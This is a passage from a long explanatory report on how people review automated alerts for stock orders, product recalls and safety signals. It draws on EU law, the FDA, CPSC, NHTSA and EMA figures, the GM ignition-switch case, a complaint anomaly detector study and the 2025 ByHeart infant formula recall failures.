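She also needs the authority to refuse the system's recommendations. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even a reviewer with the authority to refuse may hesitate to use it, because she could be blamed if the system's recommendation proves correct. Pellow should judge her refusals by the evidence she had at the time.

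The time a review needs depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Ten minutes may be enough to check a stock order but not to assess six medical complaints. Pellow should also match its routing rules to the hours reviewers have. If the planner has 20 hours a month for reviews, she can check 120 orders at ten minutes each, and a rule that sends her 300 will force her to rush or leave some unread.

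Sales or volume targets can undermine even a reviewer who has the knowledge, authority and time to check alerts properly. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

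Employers can also put less direct pressure on reviewers. The EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's research centre tested how well 1,400 professionals corrected biased recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when the company had only implied them.

A marketing manager whose bonus depends on sales therefore shouldn't be the only person who approves a campaign, and whoever decides on a recall shouldn't report to her. The person who knows most about a campaign is often the one who wants to run it, so an independent reviewer may know less about it. Pellow could let the manager design the campaign and have someone from another department approve its audience and budget.

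A safety reviewer also needs a deputy for nights, weekends and holidays, with the same access and authority. A deputy who has to wait for the manager can't lift a hold or begin a recall, and a legal deadline for reporting a dangerous product may already be running. Pellow can check the arrangement by sending a practice alert on a Sunday. A stock order rarely justifies waking anyone. If no planner is available, the software can place the usual order instead.

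### What EU law requires

Two EU laws set general rules for automated decisions and AI systems, but neither requires a person to approve most stock orders or recalls.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains. An order for cold medicine is not such a decision. Where Article 22 does apply, a company can still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*.

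Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't always avoid Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. Banks decided whether to lend, but the German court said a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The EU court ruled that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender draws strongly. The agency must therefore comply with Article 22 itself (Ruth Boardman, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*). The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions*).

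The ruling could affect companies that score people as well as products. Supermarkets sometimes buy from individual farmers, and software like Flowr gives a supplier's reliability score 40% of the weight when choosing between suppliers. If farmers regularly lost contracts because of low scores, and the loss seriously affected them, a court might treat the score as an automated decision even though a manager signed each order. Separate rules cover advertising to consumers.

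Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's high-risk areas include recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ordering stock, monitoring complaints and advertising medicine to parents are not on the list, so Article 14 would not normally apply to Pellow's three alerts.

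The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that place targeted job advertisements, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Pellow's software might therefore be high-risk if it responded to a forecast of high demand by advertising for warehouse staff.

A manager's approval would not necessarily stop a system from being high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a recruitment system may still be high-risk even when a person makes the formal decision, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. Some systems qualify for an exemption, but the provider has to document why, including why the system doesn't profile people, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The provider would have difficulty showing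 this for software that chooses an audience from personal data.

The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A fault detector built into a lift could qualify, but software that counts complaints at the manufacturer's office probably would not.

Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed even if the technical standards are late. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

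The AI Act requires companies that use AI to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, according to Data Protection Report. This duty already applies, including to AI systems outside the high-risk list. If Pellow's forecasting software counts as AI, those staff include the planner who approves the orders and anyone who covers for her.

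## Reviewing a safety alert before a recall

Pellow's third alert in November contained only a count of complaints, nine in a week instead of the usual six. Before Pellow tells the public to stop using a medicine, someone has to read those complaints, decide whether they describe one real fault, and work out which bottles have it.

### From nine complaints to a recall notice

The reviewer starts by checking for duplicates, because one sick child can produce several reports. Six of the nine complaints describe a child who was hard to wake. If two of these, one from a mother and one from a pharmacist, concern the same two-year-old, the six complaints describe only five children. The reviewer should link the two reports instead of deleting one, since the mother may have given the batch number and the pharmacist the dose.

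She then checks what happened to each child. A feverish toddler may sleep heavily without any medicine, and a parent may have given a double dose by mistake or added another product with the same ingredient. She phones the families to ask how much they gave and when, and asks them to keep the bottle for testing.

All five bottles come from one batch, but that may not mean much if the batch made up most of the region's stock. If it made up four-fifths, five unrelated complaints would all come from it about one time in three. If ten batches were on sale in equal amounts, all five would come from the same batch only about one time in 10,000. The reviewer needs the delivery records to find out the batch's share of the stock.

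A laboratory test of the sample Pellow kept from the batch can settle the question faster than waiting for more complaints. A result showing twice the intended amount of a sedating ingredient, for example, would explain the symptoms and justify action even if only one family had complained.

Next she estimates how many people could be harmed and how badly. Of the 20,000 bottles in the batch, 8,000 are in the warehouse, 5,000 are in shops and 7,000 are in families' homes. A hold can stop the first 13,000 from being sold, but only a public notice can reach the families who have the other 7,000. The number sold therefore matters more to the recall decision than the size of the batch.

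Severity also depends on whether people would notice the danger in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ranks car defects on a chart that combines severity, warning signs and frequency. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) gives an example in which a defect that can kill without warning is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. A defect that causes only minor injuries is green until the highest frequency, where it turns yellow. Parents might not recognise an overdose because they expect a child with a cold to sleep, so Pellow should rank this fault with those that give no warning.

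The batch should already be on hold while the reviewer makes her calls, since at Pellow's costs a 2% chance of a defect justifies a hold. The recall committee then meets, on the same day if children may be in danger. It could include the reviewer, the quality manager, a doctor and a lawyer, with one named person making the decision when members disagree. If they choose to wait, they should write down why, what evidence would change their minds, and when they will meet again.

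If the committee chooses a recall, it has to set the scope. Complaints are a poor guide, because a batch may have none only because shops haven't sold it yet. The committee should trace the cause. If a faulty pump overdosed the mixture from Tuesday to Thursday, every batch mixed on those days is suspect. If the cause is unknown, Pellow can recall the batch that failed its test and hold the neighbouring batches until it has tested them.

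Pellow then notifies the regulator, the shops and the public. The notice to parents should show where to find the batch number on the bottle, describe the symptoms and explain when to call a doctor. Sending the notice doesn't take the bottles off the shelves, so their removal needs to be checked separately.

### How quickly a company has to report

The law may require a company to notify a regulator before it has finished all its checks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and most food, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles.

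Most US drug recalls are formally voluntary. The FDA's recall rules (21 CFR Part 7) set no deadline for deciding on one, but the agency asks a company that removes a product it believes breaks the law to report this immediately. A committee of FDA scientists then carries out a health hazard evaluation under section 7.41. It considers whether anyone has already been hurt, who is exposed, which of them are most vulnerable, and how serious and how likely the harm is. The FDA uses the result to put the recall in one of three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means harm is unlikely.

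A different FDA rule, section 314.81, does set a deadline. It gives the maker of a drug with an approved application three working days to report that a batch it has distributed fails its specification. Many non-prescription cold medicines are sold under general standards without an individual application, so Pellow's lawyer would need to check whether the rule applies.

The CPSC has the shortest deadline. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC's regulations allow time to investigate first, normally no more than ten working days. The agency doesn't regulate medicines themselves, but it enforces the rules on child-resistant packaging, so Pellow could have to deal with the CPSC about a bottle's cap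 and a different regulator about its contents.

In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and inform consumers and the authorities. It must also report serious accidents without undue delay. A recall notice can't use words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The business recalling the product must normally offer consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. The regulation doesn't cover medicines or food, which have their own laws.

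| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA, approved drugs** | Information that a distributed batch fails its specification | 3 working days |
| **CPSC, household goods** | Information that reasonably supports a finding of a hazardous defect | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally up to 10 working days |
| **NHTSA, vehicles** | The manufacturer knew, or should have known, of a safety defect | 5 working days to report, then up to 60 days to notify owners |
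| **EU product safety, dangerous product** | Reason to believe the product is dangerous | Immediately |
| **EU product safety, serious accident** | The manufacturer learns of the accident | Without undue delay |

The NHTSA rule includes the words "should have known", and the CPSC's regulations likewise treat a company as knowing what it would have known with reasonable care. An unopened alert may therefore start the time limit, and later serve as evidence that the company missed the deadline. Pellow should record when each safety alert arrived, who read it and when that person decided what to do.

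### How software finds a side effect among millions of reports

A batch fault shows up in one company's complaints, but a rare side effect may be visible only when someone combines reports from many countries. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, runs a database for this called EudraVigilance. It received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines on the market in 2025, according to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction and 90 days to report one that isn't serious.

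Screening software looks for disproportionality, where a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one medicine than of the reports about others. It can't calculate how often a medicine causes a reaction, because the database includes only people who reported a problem, not everyone who took the medicine.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about Pellow's medicine, of which 20 mention extreme drowsiness, and 100,000 reports about other medicines, of which 2,000 mention it. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5. A common alternative compares odds instead of shares:

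(20 / 180) ÷ (2,000 / 98,000) ≈ 5.4

With so few reports, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 8.7. Screening systems typically raise an alert when the bottom of such a range is above 1 and there are at least a few reports, so the medicine would easily qualify.

That ratio doesn't mean the medicine makes drowsiness five times as likely. Children take it when they are ill, and illness makes them sleepy. A news story about drowsiness could also prompt parents to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

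Duplicate reports also distort the ratio. If 12 of the 20 drowsiness reports repeated cases already in the database, the share would fall from 10% to about 4% and the ratio to about 2. EMA staff assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 combined reports, about twice as many as in 2024. The number rose partly because the agency had changed the algorithm that looks for matches.

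Disproportionality can also hide a real problem. If a sleeping pill added 6,000 drowsiness reports to the comparison group, the share for other medicines would rise from 2% to 7.5%, and the ratio for Pellow's medicine would fall to 1.3. Specialists call this masking. An EMA working group has studied whether the huge number of COVID-19 reports had this effect. A reviewer who suspects masking can repeat the calculation without the product that dominates the comparison.

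### What happened to 1,201 possible signals

The EMA probably publishes the best figures on how people filter safety alerts. In 2025, its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, each pairing a medicine with a possible reaction.

| Result by the end of 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | 894 | 74% |
| **Monitored** | 99 | 8% |
| **Still open** | 175 | 15% |
| **Sent to the safety committee** | 33 | 3% |

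Software screening of the EudraVigilance database produced 68% of these alerts, and most of the others came from scientific articles and foreign regulators. The European Medicines Agency doesn't break down the results by origin, so nobody outside the agency can calculate what share of the database alerts reached the committee.

National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals, bringing the total to 60. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a change in the product information for doctors and patients. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still evaluating 21. The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review.

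None of the 60 had a recall as its listed outcome. The committee's decisions included warnings about eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib and appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine. A side effect usually comes from the medicine itself, so any bottle can cause it, and the benefits may still outweigh the harm. A label change wouldn't help with Pellow's batch, because no instruction makes a double-strength medicine safe to sell. Checking whether the cases cluster in one batch is therefore one of the most useful things a reviewer can do. Clustering suggests a manufacturing fault and a recall, while an even spread across batches suggests a side effect and a new warning.

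The figures give the number of signals the reviewers closed, but not how often the reviewers were right. Some of the 894 closed signals may later prove real. To estimate how many, the agency could ask different reviewers to reassess a random sample without telling them the first decision.

From February 2018 to December 2025, companies sent regulators 61 standalone notifications of safety signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. The EU abolished the requirement to send such notifications in 2025. Even with this low yield, companies have reason to look for problems, since they may report them by other routes and only they can inspect their own production records.

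### One screener for 330 complaints a day

NHTSA also depends on people to filter reports. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes how a single employee made the first review of every complaint from drivers. In 2014 he received about 330 each working day. He spent roughly half his time on other duties, which in an eight-hour day would leave less than 45 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight colleagues, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the rest again.

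The complaints were hard to sort at that speed. The screener estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong part of the car and about a quarter gave too little information to judge. Four of the eight colleagues didn't consistently search for similar complaints, in some cases because it took too long. Three people assigned to air bags had no training in them.

NHTSA also ran statistical tests on data from manufacturers, but it hadn't consistently worked out what results to expect if there were no defects. Its staff therefore couldn't tell a meaningful increase from random variation. One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its data, and some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" by using phrases such as "strange odor".

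### How NHTSA missed the GM ignition switch

Some General Motors (GM) cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee knocked the keys, shutting off the engine and cutting power to the air bags. In February 2014, GM began a series of recalls that covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. The auditors reported more than 110 deaths linked to the switch.

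NHTSA had received evidence of the fault for more than a decade, but it was filed under many headings. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under engines, another's under electrical systems, and a repair bulletin under steering. Anyone who counted complaints in one category would have seen only part of the problem.

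In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote that the ignition switch had probably moved and stopped the air bags from deploying. He had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report, but neither connected the switch to the air bag failure. One noticed that the car's data recorder showed the switch in the wrong position, but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first and last impacts. Officials told auditors that they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy.

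In November 2007, NHTSA staff considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. They decided against it and recorded no reason. A senior official asked for more information, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the case. In 2011, an internal comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems ranked the Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for deaths, but the agency still did not open an investigation.

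More alerts alone would probably not have prevented this miss. The reviewers had the key document but lacked the technical knowledge to interpret it, and the agency had no reliable way to continue a case when the person responsible for it left. Pellow can copy the trooper's method cheaply by requiring its reviewer to search complaints in every category for the symptom before she closes an alert.

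### Why new procedures did not solve the problem

Before the GM recalls, a 2011 audit by the inspector general found that NHTSA didn't track its reviews of complaints or fully document why it declined to investigate (Scovel, 2014). By the time Scovel described the audit to the US Senate in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, NHTSA had written new procedures and the auditors had closed the related recommendations. Scovel cautioned that the effect of the procedures would depend on whether staff used them.

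The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016) found that NHTSA staff now linked complaints to cases in 90 of the 99 reports examined. But 18 of 43 case files had no record of the work done before the case opened. Staff had used a new evidence checklist in only 4 of 36 preliminary investigations and in none of the 6 more advanced ones. The auditors blamed a lack of supervision.

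NHTSA later reorganised and hired more people. It says that technical experts now review every complaint and that each one goes to the team that handles the manufacturer. In 2019 the agency judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further review. The lone screener used to forward 10%, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Decisions remained slow. The inspector general's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. In September 2021, 74 of the 182 possible defects under review had no priority score, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors also followed the two highest-scoring cases in each of five divisions. More than eight months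 later, five of the ten were still under review. Three of those five were red on the risk chart, but NHTSA had not opened an investigation into them.

NHTSA's procedures didn't require an investigation for a red score, so a case could stay red indefinitely. A company can avoid this by setting a deadline for deciding on a red score. At Pellow, a red alert that the committee hasn't decided on within a day could go automatically to the chief executive. The deadline should also apply when the committee is waiting for someone else to act. In one case, NHTSA held back because it expected a manufacturer to act, and four months later the manufacturer couldn't remember the discussion.

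### Could software have found the GM defect earlier?

In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues (2026) applied an anomaly detector to about 2 million NHTSA complaints from 1995 to 2025 and nearly 25,000 posts from two car forums. The detector flagged 15,811 periods with unusually many complaints, only 321 of them from the forums.

The detector scores each combination of a vehicle and a component, such as the Ford Escape's engine, using complaints from the previous 12 months. Popular cars attract more complaints because more of them are on the road, so the score uses proportions instead of raw counts. The detector multiplies the difference between two proportions by the logarithm of the number of complaints, which gives less weight to differences based on few reports. It then converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is average. It flags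 a period when the average score over 180 days is above 0.65 with at least 99% confidence. It merges flagged periods less than a year apart and discards those with too few complaints.

The printed formula compares a vehicle's share of all engine complaints with the share of all complaints that concern engines. Those proportions have different denominators, and the first would still be larger for a popular car. A fair comparison would replace the first with the share of the vehicle's own complaints that concern its engine. The error may be only a misprint, but another team couldn't safely rebuild the detector from the description.

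In the main test, on GM recalls, the detector flagged 19 of 24 recalled models before the recall, on average 7.4 years earlier. It flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in June 2006, more than a year before NHTSA's staff considered and dropped their proposal. It flagged the other five models only after the recall, possibly because they had fewer complaints.

The long lead times probably overstate what a reviewer would have known. Jones and colleagues already knew about the defect when they searched the summaries of flagged electrical problems for the word "ignition". A language model wrote those summaries from all the complaints in each period, including later ones. The test for too few complaints also used the average over the whole period, which nobody could calculate on the period's first day. Jones and colleagues count flags from 2001 to 2007 as matching the time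 when GM knew about the fault, but they say GM's engineers became aware of it in 2004 or 2005. The earliest flags may therefore reflect other electrical faults.

A larger gap is that Jones and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. The detector produced about 540 flags a year, or ten a week, and they didn't have experts check a sample of those that never led to a recall. They acknowledge that many recalls have no earlier spike in complaints, because the manufacturer found the fault in its own tests or warranty records, and that many spikes never lead to a recall. They present the GM case as proof that the idea can work, not as a measure of how well it generally works.

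A team of specialists can manage ten flags a week, but not 330 complaints a day. Such a detector may be most useful for giving reviewers a second list to compare with their own. A flag on the Cobalt's electrical system in 2006 would have helped only if the person who received it had also looked at the air bag reports.

### Tomatoes in 2008 and cucumbers in 2011

Two food scares show the damage a public false alarm can do. In both cases, people blamed the wrong food. Neither scare began with an automated alert, but the investigators faced the same problem as Pellow's reviewer. They had to find a cause from a limited number of reports while people were falling ill.

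In spring 2008, a rare type of Salmonella began making people ill in the United States. State and CDC investigators asked patients and healthy people what they had eaten, and patients were much more likely to report raw tomatoes. On 3 June, the FDA warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas about certain tomatoes, and four days later it extended the warning nationwide.

The link to tomatoes was real but misleading, because many patients had eaten salsa and similar dishes that contain both tomatoes and hot peppers, and people may remember the tomatoes more easily. Investigators couldn't trace the tomatoes to a common source, which was a reason for doubt. Later studies of restaurant outbreaks pointed to jalapeño peppers. The FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July, after almost six weeks, and later that month found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from Mexico. About 1,500 people had confirmed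 infections, and tomato growers estimated their losses at more than $100 million.

In May 2011, an E. coli outbreak that would kill more than 50 people spread through northern Germany. A laboratory in Hamburg found a harmful type of E. coli on Spanish cucumbers, and on 26 May the city's health minister publicly named them as a source. Within days, further tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were not the outbreak strain. On 10 June, German authorities identified the source as sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony. Spanish exporters estimated their losses at €200 million a week, and the EU set aside €210 million to compensate vegetable growers in several countries.

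The Hamburg test justified removing the contaminated cucumbers from sale, but blaming them for the outbreak required a match between the strains. A company can make the same distinction in its notices. If Pellow knows that a batch is too strong but not whether it harmed the five children, it should recall the batch and say that it is still investigating their illness.

Both false alarms were also misses, because people kept eating the contaminated peppers and sprouts while officials warned them about other foods. After a hold or a recall, a reviewer should therefore check whether new cases fall as expected, allowing for reporting delays. If they don't, the company may have removed the wrong product.

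### Recalls and delistings caused by software alone

Very few documented cases show an automated alert directly causing a recall, a mistaken recall notice or the removal of a product from an online marketplace for safety reasons. The EMA's figures, the NHTSA audits and the study by Jones and colleagues contain none. In the EMA and NHTSA cases, people reviewed alerts before acting on them, and the study by Jones and colleagues applied its detector to past data.

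The lack of cases doesn't prove that such errors are rare. A car maker must tell NHTSA how it identified a defect, so an automated alert could appear in the public record of a vehicle recall. A wrongly removed marketplace listing may leave no public trace beyond the seller's complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to explain removals to sellers, state whether they used automation, and send the explanations to a public database. The database makes it possible to count automated removals, but not to tell which of the removed products were dangerous.

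A marketplace can limit the damage from a mistaken alert by treating an automated removal as a hold. If its software matches Pellow's recall notice to a listing, the marketplace can suspend sales at once. A person should then compare the product and batch number with the notice before the marketplace emails past buyers, because relying on the name alone could mean telling thousands of parents to throw away a safe medicine.

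## Checking that a recall order has reached the shelf, the till and the promotions

When Pellow's committee decides to recall the batch, 5,000 of its bottles are in shops that Pellow doesn't own. Taking them off sale involves several teams and computer systems, any one of which can keep handling the medicine as an ordinary product.

### What a shop has to do

Pellow sends each retailer's head office a notice with the product code, the batch number and instructions. Head office forwards it to the shops and puts a sales block on the code so that tills reject the item. Shop staff take the bottles off the shelves and lock them away. Other teams remove online listings, cancel orders, stop promotions and contact customers who have bought the medicine.

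A sales block is fast, but most tills can't distinguish between batches. The usual barcode identifies the product and pack size, while the batch number is printed elsewhere on the pack. Blocking one code therefore stops sales of good bottles as well as suspect ones, and misses any other pack size with its own code. Pellow should ask retailers to block every size that could contain the faulty mixture, then lift the block in each shop once staff have removed the batch. Newer square barcodes can include a batch number, so a till could block only the recalled bottles if its software checked that number.

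The recall also has to reach the ordering software. Otherwise the software will treat the empty shelf as a shortage and order more, and the warehouse may send bottles from the same batch. If a customer returns the medicine and the till records an ordinary refund, staff may put the bottle back on sale. A discount scheduled weeks earlier can begin after the recall if the promotions software has no link to the list of blocked products.

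A retailer can email people who ordered online or used a loyalty card, but it has to rely on posters and public announcements to reach someone who paid cash.

### The ByHeart recall

ByHeart is a small US maker of powdered infant formula. On 7 November 2025, the CDC told the FDA that the formula might be causing infant botulism, an illness in which bacteria grow in a baby's gut and produce a toxin that can stop the baby breathing. The FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025 Executive Incident Summary* (2026) reports that 84 infants in the United States received treatment for botulism between August and 10 November, and that 36 of them had consumed powdered formula. Of those 36, 15 (42%) had consumed ByHeart, a brand with about 1% of sales.

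The FDA phoned ByHeart at 8 p.m. on 7 November to request a recall, and the company recalled two batches the next day. Its notice, in MANNA FoodBank's *In Response to a Broader FDA Investigation, ByHeart Initiates a Voluntary Recall*, lists one barcode number for both batches and says the batch code is on the bottom of the can. Shop staff who wanted to remove only those two batches had to turn over every can.

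On 11 November, ByHeart extended the recall to all its formula, both cans and single-serve packs. Later tests found the bacterium in at least two other batches, so the wider recall was justified. It should also have been easier to carry out, since nobody needed to read batch codes any more.

Many shops nevertheless kept the formula on their shelves. FDA (2025) told food companies that federal, state and local inspectors had made over 4,000 checks and found recalled formula on sale at more than 175 locations in 36 states. In several cases, shops had put returned formula back on the shelf. The ratio of locations to checks, about 4%, isn't a reliable estimate of the share of shops that failed, because the FDA doesn't explain how inspectors chose the shops or how often they went back to the same one.

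On 12 December, the FDA sent warning letters to four retailers.

| Retailer | States where shops still had the formula | Period | FDA's call to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walmart** | 21 | 12–26 November | 18 November |
| **Target** | 20 | 12–20 November | 19 November |
| **Albertsons** | 11 | 12–19 November | 20 November |
| **Kroger** | 10 | 12–19 November | 19 November |

The table can't show which retailer performed worst. A chain with shops in more states has more places where a recall can fail, and the FDA blacked out the number of shops in the published letters.

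Walmart and Kroger both received recall notices on 8 and 11 November, but some of their shops still had recalled formula on the shelves. The FDA's *Walmart, Inc. MARCS-CMS 720400* (2025) and *The Kroger Company MARCS-CMS 720464* (2025) list the same explanations from shop staff. Some hadn't heard about the recall, and some were confused about which batches it covered. Others had removed only part of the stock or had put out deliveries that arrived after the notice. Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025) reports the same explanations from Albertsons. The confusion over batches is understandable, because the first notice covered two batches and the second covered all of them, so an employee who had read only the first would have left most of the cans on sale.

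Target told the FDA that on 11 November it had blocked the barcodes for cans and single-serve packs of the recalled infant formula, according to States Newsroom's *Major retailers slow to remove recalled infant formula from shelves, FDA says* (2025). But a Target shop in New Hampshire sold a can on 16 November. Press reports on the case don't explain how the can got past the block. A block can fail if it hasn't reached every till, if it covers the wrong code or if a cashier overrides it.

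A Target shop in Arkansas advertised $2 off ByHeart's single-serve packs from 16 to 22 November, starting five days after the recall of all ByHeart products. A state inspector saw the "Sale!" sign on 20 November. If the till block worked in that shop, nobody could have bought the packs, but the shop was still advertising a dangerous product.

Walmart's reply to the accusations relied on this difference between the shelf and the till. The company said that it sold no ByHeart formula after it blocked the tills (Aleccia, 2025, *FDA accuses Walmart, Target, Kroger and Alberstons of botched botulism recalls*). That could be true even though inspectors found cans on its shelves. But formula left on the shelf still does harm if a parent with the same formula at home concludes that it must be safe. Albertsons said that it had removed the products. Target and Kroger did not immediately respond to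 States Newsroom.

The FDA told all four companies that they had provided no evidence of corrective action, although it had sent each four to seven follow-up emails. It gave them 15 working days to answer the letters.

The FDA was also slow. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, told Aleccia that the agency didn't fully share its product lists with state and local officials until 14 November. This delayed the inspectors but doesn't excuse the retailers, which had received their own notices.

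### Formula on sale in 2026

In mid-December, the FDA announced that it had received no reports of the recalled formula on shelves since 26 November. But the same announcement mentions a shop that still had it more than three weeks after the recall, which would mean until at least 29 November. On 23 January 2026, the agency was still receiving reports of the formula on shelves, according to its *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025).

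By March, inspectors had also found the formula at discount, salvage and outlet stores, according to the Michigan Department of Agriculture and Rural Development's *MDARD Continues to Find Recalled ByHeart Infant Formula Available for Sale* (2026). These stores sell goods that ordinary supermarkets have taken off their shelves. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Recalled ByHeart Infant Formula Still For Sale in Michigan* (2026) notes that no uniform system tracks those goods. Removing a product from a supermarket may therefore move it to a shop that never received the recall notice. The South Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Potentially Contaminated Infant Formula Still on Market* also asked food banks to check their stock.

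The CDC declared the outbreak over on 26 February 2026, with a final count of 48 infants. All needed hospital treatment, and none died. The last illness began on 29 November, 18 days after the full recall. Symptoms can take several weeks to appear, so the date doesn't show whether that baby drank formula bought after the recall.

In June 2026, Nara Organics recalled infant formula sold at Target because of another botulism outbreak, according to ABC News' *Nara Organics recalls baby formula sold at Target* (2026). The Michigan Department of Agriculture and Rural Development, in its *Notice of Recall* (2026), told food inspectors to check shops during routine inspections or as directed. A routine inspection could come weeks too late to protect a baby, so a retailer needs faster checks of its own.

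### Checks that would have caught these failures

Most of the ByHeart failures would have been visible to anyone who compared the recalled codes with a retailer's own records.

| Failure | Check |
|---|---|
| **A till sold a blocked can** | Try to buy each recalled product, and search every day's sales for its code |
| **Cans stayed on the shelf** | Compare each shop's stock with the block list, then count what staff removed |
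| **Staff put out new deliveries or returned cans** | Block the codes at the warehouse and the returns desk, and recount a week later |
| **A discount began after the recall** | Search current and future promotions for every recalled code |
| **Staff hadn't heard about the recall** | Have a named person in each shop confirm the removal by a deadline |
| **Salvage shops received the cans** | Require proof that someone destroyed them or returned them to the maker |

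A test purchase can reveal a faulty block before a customer gets the product, but it covers only one till. To cover every till, the retailer can search the sales records, although this finds the error only after a sale. In New Hampshire, a search on the morning of 17 November could have found the previous day's sale, allowing the retailer to fix the block and try to trace the buyer. A single sale of a fully recalled product is enough reason for someone to phone the shop, without the probability threshold that a rise in complaints needs.

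The named person should report how many bottles staff removed, since a click on "message read" doesn't show that anyone went to the shelf. Suppose a shop received 12 of Pellow's bottles from the bad batch and records show that it sold 5. If it reports removing none, someone has to find the other 7. They may be at another branch, stolen, or still in a display near the till that nobody checked. Shops that miss the deadline should get a phone call, then a visit.

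These searches work only if the block list is complete. If the list omits the single-serve packs, the software won't look for their stock, sales or promotions, and every check will appear to succeed. Whoever prepares the list should start with everything the manufacturer sells under that name, and a second person should compare the list with the recall notice.

Pellow could also connect its recall record to its own purchasing and advertising software, so that a hold on a batch automatically pauses the extra order and the campaign. Restarting them should require a person's approval. Otherwise the campaign might resume when someone lifts the hold on one batch while another is still under investigation.

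Pellow can't search a supermarket's promotions or stock records without permission, so it should include these checks in its supply contracts. If the shops have blocked the whole product, Pellow can look for further sales in the till data it already receives and call the retailer if it finds any.

### Effectiveness checks under the FDA's rules

The FDA calls this kind of follow-up an effectiveness check. Under section 7.42 of its recall rules, the recalling company is normally responsible for verifying that its customers received the notice and acted on it. The company can visit, phone or write to them. The recall strategy sets the share of customers it should contact: all at level A, more than 10% but not all at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E.

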